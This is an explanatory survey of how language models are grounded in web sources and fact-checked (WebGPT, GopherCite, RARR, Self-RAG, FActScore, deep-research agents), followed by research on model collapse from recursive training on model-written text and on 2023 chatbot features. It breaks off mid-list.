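A web page can supply the correct birthday when comparing DeepSeek-V3's three guesses can't. From 2021, researchers connected language models to sources in two ways. Some systems searched first and wrote an answer from what they found. Others took a finished text, looked for evidence on each statement, and corrected the statements that the evidence contradicted.

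### Searching before writing

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a short record of its progress, and wrote one command. It could send a search to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. A program saved each quoted passage with the title and domain of its page. Once the model stopped browsing or used up its 100 commands, it received the question again with the saved passages and wrote its answer.

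GPT-3 could not use these commands without training, so people answered about 6,000 questions in the same browser, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on their actions. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train a reward model. In the final system, the largest model researched and answered each question 64 times, and the system returned the answer that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred this answer to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time.

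Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' in 56% of comparisons and to the most popular Reddit answers in 69%. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% figure more meaningful, because the demonstrators also gave references and wrote in a similar style.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite. The system sent the user's question unchanged to Google and gave long extracts from the top results to Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Gopher then wrote a short claim and one quote to support it. While it wrote the quote, a program allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage in the source document, so the model could not invent a quote, though it could still choose a misleading one.

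The researchers prompted Gopher with a few examples, had people pick out the good answers from thousands of attempts rather than write their own, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. Raters also compared 33,242 pairs of answers to train a reward model, which chose among 16 or 64 attempts per question.

Raters counted an answer as high-quality if it was a plausible reply and the quote was enough to show it was true. GopherCite met this standard for 80% of factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% of questions from the Reddit forum. On Natural Questions, answers and Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by people reached 83.5%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure is uncertain by 6 or 7 points.

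GopherCite could also decline to answer. If the reward model scored its best attempt below a threshold, a program replaced that attempt with "I don't know". When the system declined about a third of the questions, those whose best attempts scored lowest, the share of high-quality answers among the rest rose to 90% on the Natural Questions subset and 80% on the ELI5 subset.

### Supported by a page, but false

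When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. Raters judged the answer plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 59.3% of the system's answers were rated plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative, compared with 21.2% for Gopher without search.

Menick and colleagues warn that a claim can be supported by a source and still be false, and that their set-up encourages such answers. The system could counter the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains by quoting an article that debunks it. But hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so the system has almost nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer.

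WebGPT did better than GopherCite on this test. It gave true answers to 75% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's without a browser. WebGPT and GopherCite used different base models and scoring procedures, but their treatment of sources may explain part of the difference. WebGPT's demonstrators and raters had instructions to favour trustworthy references, while GopherCite used whatever Google returned. Even so, WebGPT sometimes quoted poor sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

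References make rating easier, because a rater can compare a claim with a passage instead of researching the subject. But as Nakano and colleagues point out, training on these ratings rewards a model for selecting references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. Citations also make the model's remaining errors look more authoritative.

### Checking after writing: one sentence through RARR

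A system that checks finished text can work with any model's output. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built such a system from Google Search and PaLM. They gave PaLM a few examples of each step. One example concerns a passage about how airflow alternates between the nostrils, which includes the false sentence "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes."

1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage, including "How often do your nostrils switch?"
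2. A program sends each question to Google, divides the top five pages into extracts of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant extract. Here it comes from an article that reports an average of about two hours, according to a small study from 2016.
3. PaLM states how the passage and the extract would each answer the question. The answers are 45 minutes and two hours, so they disagree.
4. PaLM identifies the words that need changing and replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours". The rest stays as it was. A program rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters or half the text.

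Even this model correction goes slightly beyond its evidence, since the extract gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep.

The researchers measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that the collected evidence fully supports. Preservation is

I × max(1 − d/n, 0),

where I is 1 if the revision keeps the original intent and 0 if it does not, d is the number of single-character changes, and n is the original length in characters. In another example, PaLM wrote that an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. RARR changed the year to 2015, which is one character out of 131, so preservation was 0.99.

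Each measure is easy to maximise at the expense of the other. An editor can get perfect attribution by replacing the text with a retrieved web page, or perfect preservation by changing nothing. EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single Wikipedia sentences, reduced the two sentences about the pay commission to the statement that it was created in 2014. This statement was fully supported but left out the chairman and the report. The table shows results for PaLM's answers to factual questions. The LaMDA row refers to the research step of a Google chatbot, which had a different starting score because it gathered its own evidence.

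| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

RARR kept far more of the original text, but more than half the sentences still lacked full support. It tended to leave statements unchanged when it found no evidence for them, even if they were invented. The conflict between adding support and preserving the text explains only part of this shortfall, because the researchers reached full attribution when they edited 30 such passages by hand and still preserved 88% of the text.

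### Self-RAG: deciding when to search

Retrieval can also make answers worse. In tests by Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, ChatGPT answered 74.3% of trivia questions correctly without documents and 65.7% with them. On true and false claims about public health, its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 54.7%. The researchers therefore trained a model to search only when it expected documents to help, and to grade what it found. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for giving a model documents to write from.)

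The model, a version of Llama 2, learned to write special markers between its sentences. One indicates whether to fetch documents. The others record whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the whole answer is on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 first labelled several thousand examples for each kind of marker. A second Llama model learned to imitate those labels and added markers to 150,000 training examples. The main model then trained on these examples, so it learned the judgement behind its "self-reflection" indirectly from GPT-4.

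When the model calls for documents, it writes one candidate for the next sentence from each passage. Each candidate's score is

p + R + S + 0.5U,

where p is the probability of the sentence, and R, S and U are the probabilities that the model gives to the best grade for relevance, support and usefulness. If two candidates differ only in S, 0.8 against 0.3, the first wins by half a point. Developers can change the weights without retraining. Giving S more weight made the citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

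The models in the table have 7 billion weights, except ChatGPT in the last row. Citation precision measures how well the cited passages support the text.

| Model | Questions about little-known subjects | Supported facts in biographies | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without retrieval | 14.7% | 44.5% | – |
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 38.2% | 78.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same tasks, with retrieval | 48.7% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
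| Self-RAG | 54.9% | 81.2% | 66.9% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8% | – | 65.1% |

In biographies, nearly all the improvement came from retrieval, and the markers added only 3 points. The markers helped more with questions about little-known subjects. The difference in citation precision is very large, but the other Llama models had not been trained to cite passages, so part of it probably comes from learning to cite at all.

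A related method, Corrective RAG, has a separate model grade the retrieved documents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method searches the web if none of them passes, and otherwise removes irrelevant sentences before the main model writes its answer.

### FActScore: counting single facts

The figures for biographies come from a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. A sentence can be partly right, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were, so they split each text into statements that contain one piece of information. "She was born in Graz in 1921", for instance, becomes one statement about the place and another about the year. The score is

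supported facts / all facts.

If Wikipedia supports 13 of the 20 facts in a biography, the score is 65%. A model's score is the average over all the biographies it writes, so refusals don't lower it.

People checked biographies of 183 subjects in this way, at a cost of about $4 per text:

| System | FActScore | Facts per biography | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 26.3 | 0.5% |
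| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 34.7 | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search | 71.5% | 40.8 | 9.3% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also dropped sharply for rarer subjects, although it could have scored 100% by copying their Wikipedia articles. However, the measure counts irrelevant facts as failures, and PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Irrelevant facts made up more than half of the 28.5% counted as failures, so the share that was actually unsupported was much lower. Its citations didn't indicate accuracy, since it gave them for 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

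The researchers also automated the measure, which let them test directly how much sources help a model check facts. When ChatGPT judged the facts in its own biographies from memory, it rated 90.1% true. With passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, it accepted 65.1%, much closer to the 58.3% that human checkers accepted. Using automatic checks, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 was about as accurate as ChatGPT but gave 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. The 7-billion-weight versions of Vicuna and Alpaca scored about 40%.

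FActScore favors short answers because it doesn't penalize a model for leaving out important facts. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version that runs on open models, relies on the same assumptions. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies but would fail for most political arguments.

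### Correcting summaries of research papers

A model checking a summary doesn't need to search for sources, because it can use the texts that were summarized. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) studied summaries of academic papers at Elicit, a company that makes a tool for searching such papers. Each summary answered a user's question from the abstracts of eight papers. The study counted a claim as a hallucination if the abstracts did not support it, even if other sources might.

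One method resembles Chain-of-Verification. A model compares each sentence of a summary with the abstracts it cites and explains any problem. A program collects the criticisms, and the model rewrites the summary using all of them. Checking claims separately seems to help. On a test of detecting hallucinations in summaries, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when each claim had its own prompt and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims at once.

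| Model | Hallucinations per summary | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

By contrast, when GPT-4 simply looked for false claims in a whole summary and revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13.

The figures in the table are estimates. The researchers read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied all the automatic counts by two thirds. They used the same factor before and after correction, although false alarms may be more or less common in corrected text. They also used the same kind of check to guide the corrections and to count the remaining errors, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

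Many of the errors were hard to see. One abstract described an investigation into whether certain family doctors obtained shorter waiting times for their patients, but the summary reported that these doctors did. Other summaries slightly exaggerated a finding or implied a link between two independent findings.

### Where the checking goes wrong

A fact check can fail at the search step, before a model judges any evidence. RARR searched with questions because searching with the sentences themselves tended to find pages that repeated them. A search for the sentence that California produces more peaches than Georgia, "the Peach State", found an article that agreed. A search for the neutral question of which state produces the most peaches found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

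The source itself may also be wrong. Min and colleagues traced one error to a Wikipedia article in which a table listed one award for a film, while the text claimed several and cited a news report that did not support this. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would solve the problem, since even good reference works contain mistakes and no list would cover every subject.

The model also has to read the evidence correctly. RARR changed a correct statement, that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992, after finding a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, which shows reruns. In another case, RARR found evidence that Homer Simpson has four fingers on each hand and corrected the number, but left in the contradictory conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

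Some claims can't be verified from any single page. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupation. RARR also struggled with the statement that video games require electricity, because people rarely write this down.

A 2025 experiment shows the combined effect of these problems. GPT-4o wrote news reports, and researchers extracted 697 claims from them by hand. Only 165 were true. GPT-4o then judged each claim, first from memory and then with up to five search results. The remaining verdicts, 2% or fewer in each column, were right but badly reasoned.

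| Verdict | True claims, from memory | True claims, with search | False claims, from memory | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 67% | 38% | 70% |
| Wrong | 2.4% | 15% | 5.5% | 13% |
| None | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

With search, the model caught nearly twice as many false claims, but it also rejected more true ones and accepted more false ones. Of the claims it judged true, 83% were true when it relied on memory and 62% when it used search. Search would therefore help a journalist find suspicious statements but make the model a less reliable guide to which statements are safe to print.

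The main reason was poor search. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 followed irrelevant results, 10 followed no results, and 27 came from faulty reasoning. The researchers suspect that finding no results prompted the model to guess that a claim was false. Local news was especially difficult. Even without search, the model failed to reach a sound verdict on 80% of local claims, compared with 39% of national ones, probably because its training text contained less about local events.

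### Research assistants in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 several companies offered research assistants that run dozens of searches and write long reports with citations. Measurements of their accuracy vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a 2025 benchmark on which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's assistant and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a newer benchmark based on real users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

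In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) opened the pages that 14 models had cited in their reports and used another model to compare the pages with the reports. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, with GPT-5.4 at 47.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 highest at 76.8%. A reader who only glances at a cited page will therefore often wrongly believe that it supports the claim.

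When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, letting the models search more, the share of claims supported by their cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too much material. But the scoring may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

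Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors to individual models in three open-source assistants, which use separate models to search, take notes and write the report. The researchers compared what each model wrote with the material it had received, and also counted missing or incomplete citations as errors. Models that summarised one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% for summaries of several documents and 70.8% for research notes. The model that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them, and about 31% of these were hallucinations.

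The researchers therefore gave the final model excerpts from the sources instead of the notes, and told it not to use information without a citation. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by about 5 percentage points. The automatic error labels are only fairly reliable, matching human judgement on 76% of 50 sentences.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared assistants' conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. For each of three research assistants, more than half the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, and over 95% contained at least one that the review did not support. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a single unsupported fact is enough to count a conclusion, and a fact missing from the review may still be true. If each conclusion contained ten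 facts and each fact had a 70% chance of being supported, 97% of conclusions would include an unsupported one. The reviews supported 60.9% of the individual facts in the conclusions of OpenAI's o3-deep-research.

A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every sentence has a source. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used one model to collect evidence for each of a report's main conclusions from the documents it cited, and another to collect evidence against it. A third model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. For example, one report judged a certain method of generating images more promising than its rival. A paper it cited did say that the method beat its rival in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed that it scored lower on an automatic test.

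These are the results for one of four sets of questions, with about 65 reports per system:

| System | Conclusions materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

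Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the two GPT systems, so the model that looked for counter-evidence had more material to search. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of documents made almost no difference among reports by the same system. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the cited documents in full can reduce overstatement, but GPT Luna, one of the two most careful systems in the table, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

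## Does repeated training on model-written text make models worse?

Language models now write many of the web pages that future models will train on. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) argued that if models kept learning from earlier models' output, each generation would lose part of what the previous one had learned, beginning with rare cases, until its output bore little resemblance to the original data. They called this model collapse. Their mathematics assumes that each generation's text replaces all earlier training text, and most of the later debate is about whether that is true of the data developers use.

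### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a collection of 1,000 sentences about birds includes one about the kakapo. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new sentences, each with a 0.001 probability of being about the kakapo. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new sentences can't learn that the kakapo exists, and neither can any later model trained only on its predecessor's output.

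A bird with 50 sentences is safe in the first round, but its share of the sentences also drifts at random, and after enough rounds only one bird is left. Each bird's chance of being the last one equals its original share, which is 5% for this bird. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

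This is sampling error, which Shumailov and colleagues consider the main cause of collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), the version of their paper published in Nature, adds two other causes. The first is that the model class may be unable to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks, however many points it is fitted to. The second is that the learning procedure may not find the best model in the class, even with unlimited data. On its own, the first cause does damage only once, because a bell curve can represent the output of another bell curve exactly, while sampling error recurs in every round.

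### The normal distribution, fitted to itself

In the simplest case, we draw 100 points from a normal distribution with variance σ² and fit a new normal distribution to them. Its mean m is the average of the points, and its variance is

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x₁₀₀ − m)²] / 100.

We then throw the points away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat. Points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so s² is on average only 99% of the variance it estimates. After t rounds its expected value is

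0.99ᵗ · σ²,

which is 90% of the original variance after 10 rounds and 37% after 100.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the 1% bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 under this corrected formula. Its expected value stays at σ² only because a few runs with very large variances offset the many that shrink. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 36% of the original variance. With the uncorrected formula, the median is about 13% and the average is 37%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs therefore matter more than averages, because training a whole sequence of large models many times is too expensive.

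The mean also drifts. In the first round it misses the true value by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and later errors add to this like the steps of a random walk. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that this drift, not the loss of rare values, makes the expected distance from the original distribution grow without limit in the theorem.

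The variance shrinks more slowly when each round uses more points. With a million points per round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and there have been few generations of them, so sampling error alone should hardly affect common words and grammar. But it could make models lose facts that the training text mentions only a handful of times.

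### A language model trained on its own continuations

For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. They then trained the next generation of the model on this artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

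They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The sentence in the paper is ambiguous, but the scale of its graph fits this reading. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same curve as rising, then declining to a plateau 12.5 to 50% above the first model. Even the late generations therefore predicted Wikipedia text much better than the model had before any fine-tuning.

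In a second variant, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This variant also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not be the only reason the drop was small.

The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the average scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model kept writing about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations wrote more text that was very probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled.

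Part of the narrowing probably came from the way the models generated text. The researchers used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, and this removes unusual wording even when the model has learned it. They also fine-tuned an existing model, because training each generation from scratch would have taken too much energy. The decline therefore occurred under rather special conditions, and its size is weak evidence of how large a decline to expect in commercial pre-training.

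### Image models lose quality or variety

In 2023, a group at Rice University reached similar conclusions about images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained generators of faces and handwritten digits from scratch in each generation. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", a name modelled on mad cow disease, which spread when cattle ate feed made from other cattle.

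When each model trained only on its predecessors' images, faces developed a visible cross-hatched pattern and digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Adding the same real images in every round only slowed the decline, while adding enough new ones each time stopped it. Modest amounts of synthetic data could then even help, because they preserved some information from real images that earlier models had seen.

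The researchers also tested the effect of favouring typical, well-formed pictures. Most image generators have a setting that does this, and people tend to publish their best results anyway. Favouring such pictures kept the digits legible but made variety disappear faster, until the model produced little more than one version of each digit.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

People publish new web pages without deleting the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two ways of training on generated text. One replaces the previous training data with each model generation's output. The other adds that output to the original data and everything generated since.

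The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When model-written stories replaced the earlier data in each generation, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories, and one wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the earlier data instead, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. Adding data also gives later models more training text, so the researchers ran a control in which they still replaced the data but increased the amount at the same rate. Performance still declined, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests whether models preserve their starting data, regardless of who wrote it.

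A mathematical example explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a linear formula with d inputs to T data points, whose values contain random noise of variance σ². It then generates new values from its formula, with fresh noise, for the next generation. The error after n generations is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × F(n),

where F(n) depends on what happens to the old data:

| Generation n | Replaced, same amount each time | Replaced, growing amount | Everything kept |
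|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error to what it inherits, so F(n) = n. If all the data are kept, those from round i make up only 1/i of the training set in that round. Their noise therefore shifts the formula only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

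In this example, keeping the human data stops the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic data add nothing useful. After 100 rounds, the error has risen by 63%, although the training set is a hundred times larger. If people had supplied new measurements in every round instead, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value.

The result was also less clear for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that face generators still worsened slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. In an experiment with faces by Alemohammad and colleagues, where synthetic images also accumulated alongside the real ones, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues took this as evidence of collapse because the models had become worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse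 because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found eight definitions of "collapse" in 28 papers, including these two.

In the original paper, Shumailov and colleagues were closer to their critics' position than the debate suggests. They also tried the normal-distribution example with all earlier data kept, and the errors became much smaller. They recommended preserving access to human text as well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly changed the default assumption from replacing earlier data to keeping it, which fits the history of pre-training better. Meta, for example, trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and then 15 trillion tokens.

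### What a filter changes

So far the generated data have gone into the next training set unchecked. A verifier can add information that the sampling process lacks.

Suppose 80% of the training answers are right, but the model that learns from them gets only 70% right. Without a filter, the next model trains on those answers and does even worse. A filter that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would raise the share of right answers to 87.5%, by the earlier formula for verifiers. The filter therefore removes more errors than a round of training adds.

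*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reviews earlier work in which a verifier or fresh real data prevented decline, and reports that no closed loop without outside knowledge had been found to prevent it completely. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) likewise cites three studies from 2024 in which a verifier prevented collapse. Developers can also repair synthetic data instead of discarding it. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) analyses loops in which a person or a program with expert knowledge corrects the data before the next round.

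This explains why self-training with an answer key could raise scores over several rounds while the model in the Wikipedia experiment got worse. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated training on purely synthetic data helps less and less and eventually does harm. Scores can also fall because of overfitting, as happened when ReST-EM was used on a small set of programming problems. More problems would help prevent overfitting, even if a model wrote all the solutions.

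However, a filter protects only what it tests. An answer key can be used to reject wrong solutions, but it can't restore a correct method that the model has stopped using. A preference for typical output makes the loss of variety worse. In the example with 100 points, suppose the generator reduces the variance of its output by 20% each round to avoid odd results. After ten rounds, the expected variance is about 10% of the original, whereas with sampling error alone it would be 90%. Each point still looks normal, so a filter that examined points one at a time would miss the loss of variety.

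### Model-written text on the web in 2026

In the largest survey so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training data. They estimate that about 24% of pages with a substantial amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

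*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues, and one of the same detectors. Pew's focus on English can't explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. However, they corrected their estimate for text that detectors miss or wrongly flag, whereas the Pew figure is the share of pages that the detector flagged. The gap is large enough that neither number should be treated as exact.

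New pages contain much more model-written text than the web as a whole. In the Pew sample, over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that about half of new English-language articles were model-written, a share that had barely changed since early 2025.

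On the web as a whole, model-written text is therefore adding to human writing more than replacing it, because most pages still come from people. But old pages don't cover recent events. To train a model on anything that happened after 2022, developers have to use sources from a time when models were already writing part of the web.

The share of pages containing AI text also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group, which consists largely of small businesses and personal sites. Pew found signs of AI text on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Developers can reduce the amount of AI text in their training data by choosing sources, but they would also lose human writing from small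 sites. AI text may be more common in search results than on the web overall. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classified about 10% of the sites in Bing's results for how-to questions as mostly model-written, compared with 4.3% of randomly chosen sites.

Developers filter web text before training on it. FineWeb-Edu, a collection that Yang and colleagues describe, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, much as phi-1's developers had selected code. Because such a filter selects pages by quality rather than origin, it will remove a lot of automated spam but may well keep a chatbot's polished explanation, including any mistakes in it.

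### How much human text is enough?

One disputed claim is that even tiny amounts of synthetic text do serious harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also says that a small proportion can be enough to do harm. Web crawls passed 0.1% synthetic text years ago, and language models have kept improving. The proof concerns gains from more data of the same kind, whereas developers also filter their data, enlarge their models and change how they train them, so this progress doesn't refute it. But it does show that the proof is a poor guide to practice. The experiments in which a mixture with one-third rewritten web text sped up pre-training also suggest this, although the model in them was rewriting human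 pages rather than inventing new ones.

Researchers also disagree about how much human text protects a model. Ten per cent was nearly enough in the Wikipedia experiment, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares do not stop collapse and treats the required amount as an open question. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, collapse depends on where a model's data comes from rather than on the percentage that is synthetic. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes, directly or through other models, only from stable sources, but it collapses if unstable sources can reach it through the network.

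Schaeffer and colleagues consider the predictions of catastrophe overstated, but they still take the disappearance of rare material seriously. Ordinary tests can easily miss it. If 1% of a model's test text concerns rare subjects, and the model's loss on that part doubles from 3 to 6 while the rest stays at 3, the average loss rises only from 3 to 3.03. A developer could mistake that increase for random variation between training runs.

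## Why were such systems not widely available in 2023, and which parts were?

In 2023, most of this research reached the public through the training done before a model's release, when developers could filter, mix and test model-written text. Claude had been trained on a model's preferences, and GPT-4 had produced some of its own training data, but users could see only search functions and citations. No major company offered a chatbot that kept learning from its own output after release, and the companies explained only some of their reasons.

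### What people could use

Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in March 2023. It had trained Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers using written principles. In May it published Claude's principles, some of which drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others on Apple's terms of service.

Microsoft's Bing Chat, launched in February, searched the web before answering and put numbered citations in its text. ChatGPT had no search function until May, when OpenAI added browsing for paying subscribers. OpenAI switched it off on 3 July. According to the help-centre article quoted in CMSWire's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT Bing web browser plugin*, users who asked for the full text of a web page might get it, and OpenAI wanted "to do right by content owners". Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* adds that the feature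 reportedly gave access to articles behind paywalls. The stated reason was therefore publishers' rights, not wrong answers. Browsing returned in late September.

From September 2023, users of Google's chatbot Bard could press a button to compare the statements in an answer with search results. Bard marked a statement green if Google Search found similar content and orange if it found differing content or nothing relevant. RARR had also searched for evidence on a finished text, but it then corrected the text, while Bard left any correction to the user.

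| Product | What it took from the research | Who or what judged the output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Training on AI preferences | A model with written principles, and human raters |
| GPT-4 | Training on its own corrected answers | GPT-4 and human raters |
| Bing Chat | Search before answering, with citations | The reader |
| ChatGPT with browsing | Search before answering | The reader |
| Bard's button | Search after answering | A search program, then the reader |

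### GPT-4's part in its own training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, how OpenAI built the dataset and nearly everything else about the training, citing competition and safety. The accompanying document on risks, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, does describe how OpenAI produced training data to reduce closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model adds something that is not in the text it was given to work from.

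1. GPT-4 answers a prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a report on repairs to a bridge, and GPT-4's summary gives a cost of 2 million euros that the report never mentions.
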